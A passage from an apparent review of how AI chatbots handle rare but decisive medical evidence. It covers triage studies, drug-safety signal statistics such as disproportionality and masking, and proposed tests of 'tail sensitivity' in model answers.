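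In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health seems to have given the evidence too little weight. The patient had low oxygen, weak airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together indicate approaching respiratory failure. Mount Sinai notes that the tool identified early warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. It often cited reassuring signs, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. However, it under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 answers with the measurements and 15 of 16 without them, so ignoring the carbon dioxide level cannot be the main problem.

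For ketoacidosis, the measurements seem to have made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the condition in five of 16 answers with them and in none without them. The measurements confirmed the condition, but they also showed normal potassium and kidney function, which ChatGPT Health called reassuring in some of its explanations. This looks like the competition between common and rare evidence in the earlier experiments, except that here the ordinary and decisive findings come from the same patient.

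Including laboratory results also affected whether ChatGPT Health showed a notice directing people in crisis to a helpline. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in all 16 answers without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. In another, it appeared in seven answers without them and in all 16 with them. The tool was inconsistent, but these results do not show that extra information generally makes it miss the danger.

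### How the answer format changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 60 cases without the 16 variants. They kept the original format in one condition. In others, they rewrote the case as a patient might describe it and either let the model answer freely or made it reply with one letter. The table shows how many of 12 answers recommended going to an emergency department immediately. Where it gives two numbers, two automated judges disagreed.

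| Case | Original format | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share under-triaged | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% figure for free answers comes largely from how the judges fitted the advice to the scale. When ketoacidosis was described without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", and the judges often chose the first. A clinician who reviewed two answers about the symptom-only cases considered both safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed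 an emergency department. That clinician co-wrote the study, so an independent review would be more convincing.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also cause failures. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in only four of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

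The researchers couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so the re-test doesn't rule out the original finding about it. The re-test does show that other models don't reliably reproduce the 52%, and that a single percentage depends heavily on how the test elicits and scores an answer. In 60% of the free answers, the urgency depended on something the patient would have to check or report. A patient could normally reply with that information, but both studies ended after one answer.

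### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used many more emergencies and found a much lower rate of under-triage. The study gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases, 28 of which were emergencies. Of the 415 answers to emergency cases, 23 (5.5%) under-triaged the case. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the answers come from only 28 cases.

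In all 23 misses, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence for nearly every answer, so it was no guide to accuracy. They often identified that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but rated the case less urgent because it lacked a standard sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent or violence. This suggests that the chatbots relied too much on familiar signs, though the only evidence is their own explanations, which may not reflect what caused their answers.

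These rates also come from messages that contained every relevant fact. Someone with psychosis or mania may not mention the decisive sign, or may not regard it as a symptom. The study did not test whether the chatbots would ask about it.

### Too many warnings

Of the 786 wrong answers in the psychiatric study, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots made this error 80% of the time for cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians disagreed more about intermediate cases, but the chatbots did worst on these cases even when most clinicians agreed.

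The over-triage by ChatGPT Health is harder to interpret. In cases that people could monitor at home, it over-triaged 34% of the time with measurements and 95% without them, but even advice to see a doctor within a few weeks counted as over-triage. There were only four such scenarios, and two of them, rectal bleeding in a young adult and blood in the urine after exercise, produced 50 of the 83 over-triaged answers. Advising someone with unexplained bleeding and no test results to see a doctor does not seem unreasonable.

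How much excess caution is acceptable depends on how many of the people asking have emergencies. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, ten need care immediately and 100 need it within 24 to 48 hours. At the rates in the psychiatric study, chatbots would send about nine of the ten and 48 of the 100 to immediate care. Only about one in six of those sent would need to go immediately, even if the chatbots sent nobody with a milder problem. That caution could still be worthwhile if a missed emergency does more than five times as much harm as an unnecessarily early visit. A test in which a quarter of the cases are emergencies makes the burden of unnecessarily early visits look smaller than it would be in ordinary use.

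Chatbots may be able to miss fewer emergencies without raising more false alarms. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more, but Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries between levels of urgency. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot from one set of messages and applied it to new messages about the same cases. This improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, though the correction might work less well on new cases.

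Longer lists of recommendations don't reliably make advice safer. In the first version of *First, do NOHARM*, the number of actions a model recommended did not correlate with its number of harmful errors. Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest among those with a moderate tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value.

None of these studies measures warning fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which excessive and irrelevant drug information made patients less likely to take their medicine properly. The 101 physicians in the trial left out some of GPT-5.4's good suggestions, perhaps because there were too many, but haste or disagreement with the model would explain this equally well. A direct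 test would vary the number of minor warnings around one important warning and check whether readers acted on the important one.

The same caution can lead a model both to add too many warnings and to leave out useful information. In the alprazolam case, the patient received several warnings but not the schedule they had asked for. Rewarding a model for every extra warning could therefore make its answers longer without making it more likely to include the information it leaves out.

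### Rarity compared with other causes

In the study, ChatGPT Health sent every patient with bacterial meningitis or a torn aorta to an emergency department but missed most of the asthma cases, even though asthma attacks are far more common. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji questions whether the tool had enough training on relatively uncommon but dangerous conditions, but these results mostly suggest that rarity was not the problem. The meningitis patient had a headache, fever and a stiff neck, which medical texts describe constantly, while the asthma patient had a common disease at a stage when the danger was not yet obvious. Atypical or early presentation explains the misses, including the psychiatric ones, better than rarity does.

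The physicians who rated omissions for NOHARM judged how much harm each could do, not how often the missing action appears in writing, and many of the omissions may concern routine tests or follow-up. Researchers could count how often each recommended action appears in an open training collection and check whether models omit the rarer ones more often at the same level of severity. Without that check, the large share of omissions is not evidence that models neglect rare facts. The gap in *IatroBench* concerns caution, since its clearest example involves information that the model readily gave to a doctor and that a free manual explains to patients.

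One older audit of chatbots' drug information comes closer to testing the effect of rarity. In June 2024, Sametinger and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini about ten commonly prescribed cancer drugs and ten newly approved ones from the same classes. The answers were more than 90% accurate on average but contained only 60% and 69% of the relevant information. Their quality did not differ substantially between the common and new drugs. Both chatbots were least complete on precautions, which fits the finding that general prose covers contraindications poorly. Copilot cited web pages, so searching may have hidden a difference in what its model had learned about the two groups of drugs.

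Answers about familiar drugs can also be incomplete. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5* (Cornelison, Axon and colleagues, 2025) found critical safety failures, mainly omissions, in eight of 87 answers about whether common non-prescription medicines are safe for pregnant women. The reviewers agreed only moderately about correctness and even less about safety. Developers have long since replaced the models in both audits, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

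## How drug-safety monitoring finds weak signals

Drug regulators have long had to notice rare harms among many common complaints. A dangerous reaction may appear in eight reports while millions of others describe headaches and nausea. Regulators compare the number of reports of a reaction with the number they would expect, and experts then read the reports that stand out. This comparison also shows the exact way common evidence can hide rare evidence, which is harder to see inside a language model.

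### Why trials miss rare harms

If a drug causes a particular reaction at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases among n trial patients is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a trial with no cases can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. A trial with no cases among 3,000 patients is compatible with a reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users.

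If a drug reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including a case, and a single case could easily be a coincidence. Qin and Chen (2026) add in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* that trials in children usually cover a narrow range of ages and follow patients for a limited time.

Harms confined to a small group are even harder to find. In the clinic records described earlier, flare-ups of myasthenia gravis followed 2.4% of ciprofloxacin courses. A trial would need about 125 patients with the disease for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flare-up. Since 1 adult in 3,100 has the disease, a trial open to all adults would need nearly 390,000 participants.

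### What a spontaneous report is

After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, in which someone such as a doctor or patient describes a harm that seems to have followed a medicine. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, holds about 40 million of them, excluding suspected duplicates and some others.

These reports are not a random sample of harms. According to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025), a harm is counted only after someone recognises the event, connects it with the drug and reports it, and someone then translates the description into a standard term. Cases drop out unevenly at every step, because people are more likely to report an event if it is severe, the drug is new or the reaction has been in the news.

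### Comparing reports with an expected number

Take a database of two million reports, of which 1,000 name a certain drug. Eight of those 1,000 describe the event of interest.

| | Reports with the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 8 | b = 992 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 1,997,000 | 1,999,000 |

Eight looks tiny beside 2,000, but the event appears in 0.8% of the drug's reports and in only 0.1% of the others. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

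PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 8.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, and for a rare event it is almost the same:

ROR = (a × d)/(b × c) = 8.05

A ratio well above 1 is a sign of *disproportionality*, meaning that the drug and the event are reported together more often than we would expect from their separate reporting rates.

The *information component* (IC) starts from the number of reports we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. Of the two million reports, 2,008 describe the event, so we would expect 1,000 × 2,008 / 2,000,000, or 1.004, among the drug's reports. One common version is

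IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5)] = log₂(8.5/1.504) = 2.5

An IC of 0 means that the observed number equals the expected one, and without the added halves each extra unit would mean twice as many reports. (Qin and Chen use an older version with a different correction.)

The added halves are a form of *shrinkage*, which pulls estimates based on little evidence towards 0. If we expect 0.05 reports and find one, the raw ratio is 20. It is also 20 if we expect one report and find 20, but the second result is much less likely to be due to chance. The IC is 1.4 in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

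Analysts usually flag a pair when the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0. In the worked example it is about 1.3, so the eight reports are enough. With this version of the formula, a pair needs at least three reports to be flagged, even if the expected number is almost zero. Shrinkage therefore prevents many false alarms, but it also means that the very first reports of a new harm are not flagged. As Fusaroli and colleagues point out, it protects only against chance, not against systematic bias in who reports what.

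The choice between these statistics matters less than where analysts set the threshold. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 algorithms based on five statistics in seven databases, using known reactions to 220 products. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, while all five statistics could achieve about the same results. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), a low threshold produces more signals than anyone can investigate, most of them probably false, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions.

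### How one drug can hide another

Suppose the database then gains a second drug with 50,000 reports, of which 20,000 describe the same event. The drug may cause the event, or a lawsuit may have encouraged people to report it.

| Drugs in the comparison group | Event reports | All reports | PRR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| With the second drug | 22,000 | 2,049,000 | 0.75 | −0.4 |

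The first drug still has eight event reports among 1,000. But the event now appears in 1.07% of the other reports, so 0.8% looks slightly low and the signal disappears, which is called *masking*. Removing the second drug's reports, or *unmasking*, restores the original values. According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the expected number is based on the assumption that most of the other drugs have no link with the event, and masking occurs when a few drugs with a strong link dominate the reports.

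Fusaroli and colleagues give a real example of masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. They account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. By 2003 there were 15 such reports for the antidepressant venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. Without the statin reports, there were 14 compared with six expected, enough for a signal. In the full database the signal did not emerge until 2010, so masking may have delayed it by seven years.

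The effect can be much larger. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied reports of bone death outside the jaw among 20.7 million reports in the FDA's database. They picked 34 control drugs, such as antihistamines and statins, that could not plausibly cause it. Without masking or other bias, the controls' reporting odds ratios should be about 1, but all 34 were below 1 and the median was 0.16.

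Qi and colleagues then removed every report in which a suspected drug was one of six for bone loss or one of six HIV drugs involved in litigation. These made up under 2% of all reports but 58% of the cases of bone death. The controls' median rose to 0.38, and to 0.44 when the researchers also removed steroids such as prednisone. After the first removal, 43 more drug names met all four of the study's criteria for a signal.

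Most of those 43 are probably not discoveries. Qi and colleagues note that 84% are drugs for people with cancer, transplants or other conditions in which the disease itself or steroid treatment could explain the bone death. Masking may not fully explain the low ratios, since the ratios for most of the controls stayed below 1 after both removals. The researchers attribute the ratios that remained low to other drugs with strong signals, but people who take antihistamines may also have fewer of the diseases that lead to bone death.

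Lawsuits greatly inflated the apparent link between the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil and bone death. Lawyers filed 84.5% of the 7,027 reports, and the reporting odds ratio was 158 in all reports but 6.3 in those from health professionals. It was 10.5 in Japan and 6.2 in Canada, though the Canadian figure came from only three cases. Mass reporting can exaggerate one danger and hide others at the same time.

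### How often masking matters

Masking on this scale seems to be uncommon. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) examined almost 50,000 drug-event combinations in the European database, EudraVigilance, and in a Pfizer database. About 60% of the combinations in EudraVigilance and 84% in the Pfizer database had some masking, but it was important in only 0.003%.

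Removing the drug responsible for the most masking revealed 974 new signals in EudraVigilance, including some true ones. That number equals about 2% of the combinations studied. Presumably most masking is slight but can still keep a borderline pair below a fixed threshold. Important masking also mainly affected rarely reported events, where weak signals most need protection. Bone death outside the jaw is one such event, appearing in only about 1 report in 860.

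Masking barely changes how drugs rank for a single event. In the worked example, the second drug lowers every other drug's ratio by a factor of about 11, so the highest of them is still the highest. Qi and colleagues found that unmasking multiplied most ratios by about 2.35 and left the ranking of their main signals unchanged. An assessor who reads down a ranked list for each event could still find the masked drug, but a program that applies a fixed cut-off would miss it.

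A narrower comparison group can make masking worse. VigiBase as a whole has 70 reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, where 23 would be expected. Among reports for leukaemia patients only, there are 33, where 36 would be expected. This could mean that leukaemia causes the anaemia, but Fusaroli and colleagues point out that many of the other drugs in the smaller group are also linked to anaemia. In reports about children, vaccines can cause masking. Ferrajolo (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, found that removing vaccine reports changed the odds ratios by an amount that depended on how often people report the event after vaccination.

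### Events that get attention on very few reports

Statistical methods need several reports to detect a signal, so European regulators also keep a list of *designated medical events*, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes these as "inherently serious and often medicine-related" conditions. Assessors give reports of them special attention regardless of the statistics, so a single report can start a review.

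The same report can be far more informative about one kind of event than another, partly because the prior probability that a drug was responsible differs. Suppose drugs cause half of all cases of a severe skin reaction but only 1% of headaches, and the details of a report multiply the odds of a drug cause by five. The probability that a drug was responsible then rises to 83% for the skin reaction and to just under 5% for the headache.

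Seriousness is a separate reason to prioritize a report. The 2017 guideline notes that a serious event is not obviously more likely to be caused by the drug, but it matters more if it is. In the earlier terms for deciding whether to include a warning, a designated event usually has a fairly high chance of being real and a large loss, L. The guideline also warns that prioritizing every report of a death may produce many false positives, because seriously ill people often die of their illness.

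The list may have had less effect than regulators intended. Signals about the listed events have typically been based on well over three reports, and it is not clear that they have reached the public sooner than other signals.

Detailed reports can also justify a signal when the count does not. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to light in people taking the asthma drug montelukast, slightly fewer than the 37 expected, and Fusaroli and colleagues found no subgroup in which the number was unusually high. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, had already identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. The reaction went away in four patients who stopped the drug, and returned in two of them when they took it again. Ratios leave out these details because they count every report equally.

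### From a statistical screen to a clinical judgement

*Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the centre's three steps and applies them to reports from before September 2014 about children. First, a program produced 55,108 combinations of a drug, an event and an age group. It ranked them by disproportionality, by how complete, recent and geographically widespread the reports were, and by whether the reports included a written account.

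Next, a team of pharmacists, nurses, doctors and data scientists reviewed 472 of the combinations in a week. They set aside 291 because the product information already covered the reaction well, and 152 because something else was a more likely cause or the reports contained too little information. They kept two under review and classed 27 as potential signals. Experts then read the individual reports and the medical literature in depth, and eight signals remained. Three of these later appeared on product labels.

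The team looked at fewer than 1% of the combinations, so the ranking largely determined which reports anyone read. When the team filtered for unlabelled reactions that were not disproportionate in VigiBase as a whole, about 10% of the combinations were potential signals, compared with about 5% when it filtered for serious events in general. A signal confined to children can be hidden in a database made up mostly of reports about adults. But the method found no potential signals in children under two, and it excluded any drug-event combination with fewer than three reports.

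A signal is only a reason to investigate. In the European Union, a committee of regulators may decide to do nothing for now, ask for more data or a new study, change the product information, or restrict the drug urgently.

### What the reports cannot show

Publicity can create a signal even when the harm hasn't changed. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report linking autism with the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a link, there were 42 reports, compared with 0.4 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues also describe 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in people who took the cancer drug docetaxel. About 95% of these reports list the same seven complaints, probably because they came from one lawsuit. Excluding the reports that list all seven leaves 67, fewer than the 97 expected. Treating the 886 reports as independent evidence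 would be the same mistake as a language model counting copies of a web page as separate sources.

*Sex-specific pharmacovigilance signals and time-to-onset patterns of drug-related myoclonus and epileptic seizures* explains that the databases also have no reliable denominator, because nobody records how many people took each drug without reporting anything. The 0.8% in the worked example is a share of reports, not of patients. If people reported one case in ten, there were 80 cases. The rate would be 1 in 12,500 if a million people took the drug, but 1 in 125 if only 10,000 did.

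A high ratio might still indicate a high relative risk. The European Medicines Agency's guideline cites a study that found a correlation between the two. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* notes that this study used only 15 drug-event pairs, all chosen because good evidence already supported regulatory action. The relationship could be much weaker among new signals, many of which are false.

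A signal does not prove that the drug caused the event. Insulin has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke against 114 expected, but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are 81 against 166 expected, so the disease seems to explain the signal.

The opposite error is more relevant to people with an uncommon vulnerability. The antibiotic ceftriaxone has fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among patients over 85 (31 against 13). An average over everyone can hide a danger to a small group, and splitting the data reveals it only if somebody thinks of the right group and the reports record who belongs to it.

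A broad search term can also hide a signal. For efalizumab, a drug formerly used to treat psoriasis, a search for nerve damage in the limbs finds 23 reports when 16 would be expected, a difference that could be chance. A search for one specific type of this damage finds 10 reports when 2 would be expected.

### Language models in drug-safety work

Researchers now use language models for several of these steps. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026. The models did best on narrow tasks, such as finding the names of drugs and reactions in clinical notes, and were less reliable at judging whether a drug had caused a reaction. When used to detect harmful drug interactions or safety signals, they tended to catch most of the real ones but also raised many false alarms. One of the two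 reviewers rated the evaluation design as a high risk for bias in 70% of the studies and the other in 76%, so even the good results may not carry over to routine use.

The review's results do not appear to include any test of whether a model can recognise a new reaction from a handful of reports. Extracting a reaction that a doctor has written down is a different task from noticing that three reports of it are surprising. A test on past reports would be hard to interpret, because a model asked about the venlafaxine reports from 2003 may have been trained on text about the later signal.

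The closest evidence concerns single cases. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models with experts on 337 judgements about whether a drug had caused an event. The best configuration matched the experts on 80% of the judgements. But its F1 score, which combines how many of the cases with a given rating a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that rating, was only 0.29 for "possible", compared with 0.79 or higher for "certain", "probable" and "unlikely".

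This could matter for weak signals, since early reports are often incomplete and leave room for other explanations. But the evidence is limited. Only 39 of the 337 judgements were "possible" and only five were "certain". The cases also had unusually complete dates, and newer models might do better.

Fusaroli and colleagues believe that language models have contributed to a surge of studies that draw causal conclusions from disproportionality alone.

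### What carries over to model answers

Comparing counts with an expected rate could help a model that reads many documents. Suppose a search returns twenty documents about a drug, and one reports respiratory failure. A simple count is one against nineteen. But if only 1 in 2,000 documents about similar drugs mentions respiratory failure, we would expect 0.01 such documents among the twenty, and one is 100 times that number. With a single document, the IC's interval still includes 0, so the result is a reason to check the source but not enough to believe the report.

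A list of grave harms could trigger the same check without any statistics. A system can also imitate unmasking by setting aside the documents about a drug's best-known danger and searching the rest for other dangers. This works only for documents in the context. Removing a common fact from a model's parameters is harder than deleting the statin reports, and overshadowing inside a model may not follow the arithmetic of masking.

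Counts of web pages can't be used in the same way as counts of safety reports, because a safety report normally describes one patient, whereas a web page may describe thousands, none, or the same patient as another page. Disproportionality is also used to discover unknown reactions, but the danger of ciprofloxacin for people with myasthenia gravis is already on the label. A model that omits it from an answer has left out a known risk. To give such a warning, the system needs information about whether the reader has the disease, which no reporting ratio contains.

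Regulators can also tolerate many false alarms, because experts read the reports before anyone warns the public. Star and colleagues reviewed 472 combinations, and only eight became signals. A chatbot that reported all 472 would make those eight hard to find.

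## How tail sensitivity could be measured

Tail sensitivity is the degree to which an answer or decision responds correctly to rare, decision-critical evidence. No published test appears to measure it directly. A test would have to separate rarity from severity, since a model could omit many rare facts simply because most of them are minor. It would also have to show whether an omitted fact is missing from the model or only from its answer, and whether a warning is specific to the person asking or given to everyone.

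Researchers have already built severity-weighted scores, pairs of cases that differ in a decisive finding, and a measure of how well answers acknowledge conflicting documents. A test of tail sensitivity could combine these with three methods that have only been proposed: sorting the same facts by both frequency and severity, scoring omissions in units of expected loss, and comparing warning rates between people who do and do not face a risk. Nobody seems to have tried these together on rare warnings.

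### Crossing frequency with severity

The test would begin with a list of facts, such as drug warnings, and sort them by how many training documents state each one and by how much a reader could lose without it. Kandpal and colleagues sorted trivia questions by document count, and Wu and colleagues sorted medical omissions by severity, but neither study used both measures.

Sorting warnings by frequency alone could be misleading. Suppose a model includes 90% of severe warnings and 40% of mild ones, regardless of how often they appear in text. If 80% of the rare warnings but 20% of the common ones are mild, the model includes 50% of the rare warnings and 80% of the common ones. The 30-point gap looks like neglect of rare warnings, although frequency had no effect. Reporting a separate rate for each combination of frequency and severity would show this, because the rate for severe warnings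 would be 90% whether they were rare or common.

The counts could come from an open training dataset, such as the one used to train OLMo 2, and clinicians who have not seen the counts could rate severity. Regulators' lists of designated medical events might supply some of the most severe items. Researchers would then test the model on each fact in three ways, and the pattern of results would suggest why the model omits that fact.

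| Direct question, from memory | Free answer, from memory | Free answer, with a passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Omits the fact | Includes it | The model never learned the fact or cannot recall it |
| Correct | Omits the fact | Includes it | The model knows the fact, but a general question does not elicit it |
| Correct | Omits the fact | Omits it | The model leaves the fact out although it is available |

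The last row is the clearest sign of withholding, but the model may also have treated the fact as unimportant or overlooked it among the other material. Running the same questions on the reference model would show whether preference tuning caused the omission. The passage should contain plenty of ordinary information about the drug, since a passage containing only the warning would make the task too easy.

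Scoring also needs a rule for partial inclusion. In *OmitEHR*, a model checked 2,500 high-ranking sentences from hospital notes against AI summaries. It classed 25.0% as missing and another 25.1% as indirectly related. The omission rate is therefore about 25% or 50%, depending on whether indirectly related sentences count as included.

### Weighting omissions by expected loss

The results could also feed into a single score:

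expected loss = sum over all facts of p × L × m

As before, p is the share of readers to whom a fact applies and L is the average loss they avoid by reading it. The new term, m, is the chance that an answer omits the fact. Here is an example with three side effects of an imaginary drug.

| Side effect | p | L | m | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Headache | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
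| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On average, the answers include about 85% of the side effects, but the expected loss is 0.212 units per reader, and anaphylaxis accounts for 94% of it. If the model instead omitted nausea 40% of the time and anaphylaxis 1% of the time, it would still include 85% of the side effects, but the expected loss would fall to 0.095.

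The score depends heavily on L, which includes only the loss that reading prevents, not the whole harm of the reaction. If the anaphylaxis warning prevents only 100 units of loss, because most people would call an ambulance anyway, omitting it accounts for just under two-thirds of the total. The warning is then worth only 0.05 units per reader, less than the 0.1 units of loss assigned earlier to reading it, so a good answer might leave it out.

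The nearest existing score, used by Wu and colleagues, gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones for which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the score is not an estimate of harm. It also has no separate term for probability. Each case describes one patient, and the physicians have to account for probability in their ratings.

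### Listing every risk

A model could reduce its expected loss from omissions to zero by listing every known risk, so the score also has to count the effort of reading. Suppose the imaginary drug has 20 further side effects. Omitting each one adds 0.01 units of expected loss per reader, and reading about any side effect adds 0.1 units. A model that lists all 23 loses nothing through omission but 2.3 units through reading. A model that always lists only the original three loses 0.2 units through omission and 0.3 through reading, or 0.5 in total. The model in the table would lose about 0.67 in total if it also left out the other 20.

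Existing scores only partly protect against padded answers. Wu and colleagues combine the weighted share of appropriate actions that a model recommends with the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, so harmful additions lower the score. But the second share covers only recommendations that match an item on the physicians' list, so other padding isn't penalized. They also tried penalizing answers longer than the longest expert answer, which barely changed the ranking. That result is reassuring about the models they tested, but it doesn't show how a model trained on the score would behave.

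*HealthBench*, another medical test, appears to have a similar weakness. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found that its weighted score mostly measured completeness, and that the part penalizing bad content hardly differed between the models tested. But in a separate safety test with three prompts, Gemma 3n gave 4, 11 and 15 dangerous answers, while Gemma 4 gave 0, 1 and 0.

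### Targeted warnings and boilerplate

Another way to guard against padding is to compare how often a warning appears when the risk applies and when it does not. If a model warns 90% of people who have myasthenia gravis about ciprofloxacin, but only 5% of people who say they do not have it, the warning depends on whether the reader has the condition. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the model is giving the warning to most people regardless of their condition.

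Counting warnings without checking their content cannot make this distinction. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), all 120 exercise plans mentioned contraindications, including the plans for healthy adults. Plans for patients had more safety-related sentences overall, but the average number of sentences about contraindications ranged from 10.0 to 14.4 for the four patients and was 10.6 and 11.3 for the two healthy adults. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) also found contraindications in every plan by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These plans may still have contained the right warnings for each person, but a test would have to look for those specific warnings to find out.

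Many people will not mention whether they have the relevant condition. A high warning rate may be appropriate for them, depending on whether p × L exceeds the burden of reading the warning. The comparison group should therefore consist of people who say they do not have the condition. When a person has not said either way, asking about the condition before recommending a drug should also count as a good response.

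### Changing one piece of evidence

A paired test uses two versions of a case that differ only in one decisive item and records whether the model's recommendation changes. For example, two people with the same infection could ask which antibiotic to take, with only one of them mentioning myasthenia gravis. The test compares recommendations because a model can mention a warning and still give the wrong advice.

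*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of this kind for diagnosis. A language model replaced the key findings in each case with findings that pointed to a competing disease, and kept the rest. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 51.9% of the time. The figure was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

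The researchers' conclusion that the models rely on statistical shortcuts is less certain. They chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54.3% of the original cases correctly. A model that failed to change its diagnosis may have missed the new findings without strongly favoring the more common disease. The test also covers just 49 fairly common diseases, so it measures how models use decisive evidence but not how they use rare evidence.

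A paired test needs a third version of each case, with an irrelevant item added, because a model might change its answer after any edit. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) found that details about skin or a rash could shift a model from a correct hernia diagnosis towards an allergic or skin disease. The decisive edit must also justify a different answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models wrote the smallest realistic change that should alter their own answer. Doubling a patient's weight was a valid change for a question about the dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In another case, changing a young man to a young woman was realistic but left the answer the same.

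Researchers could then repeat each pair with 0, 1, 3, 9 and 19 documents that call the drug safe. Suppose the warning changes 95% of recommendations when there are no opposing documents and 40% when there are 19. If the 19 documents are independent studies, some of this drop may be rational. If they are copies of one page, the correct recommendation is the same for 1 copy as for 19, so any drop after the first copy is an error. It would therefore be better to start with copies and test independent studies later.

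### Acknowledging conflicting documents

A model may reasonably follow the majority and still tell the reader that one document disagrees. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure something close to this. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, and a language model labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. It produces two scores, both of which are better when lower:

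CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose nineteen documents call a drug safe and one reports respiratory failure. An answer that says only "the drug is safe" has a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.05. The method counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. All twenty documents therefore count as supporting the claim "most reports found the drug safe, but one described respiratory failure," and both scores are 0.

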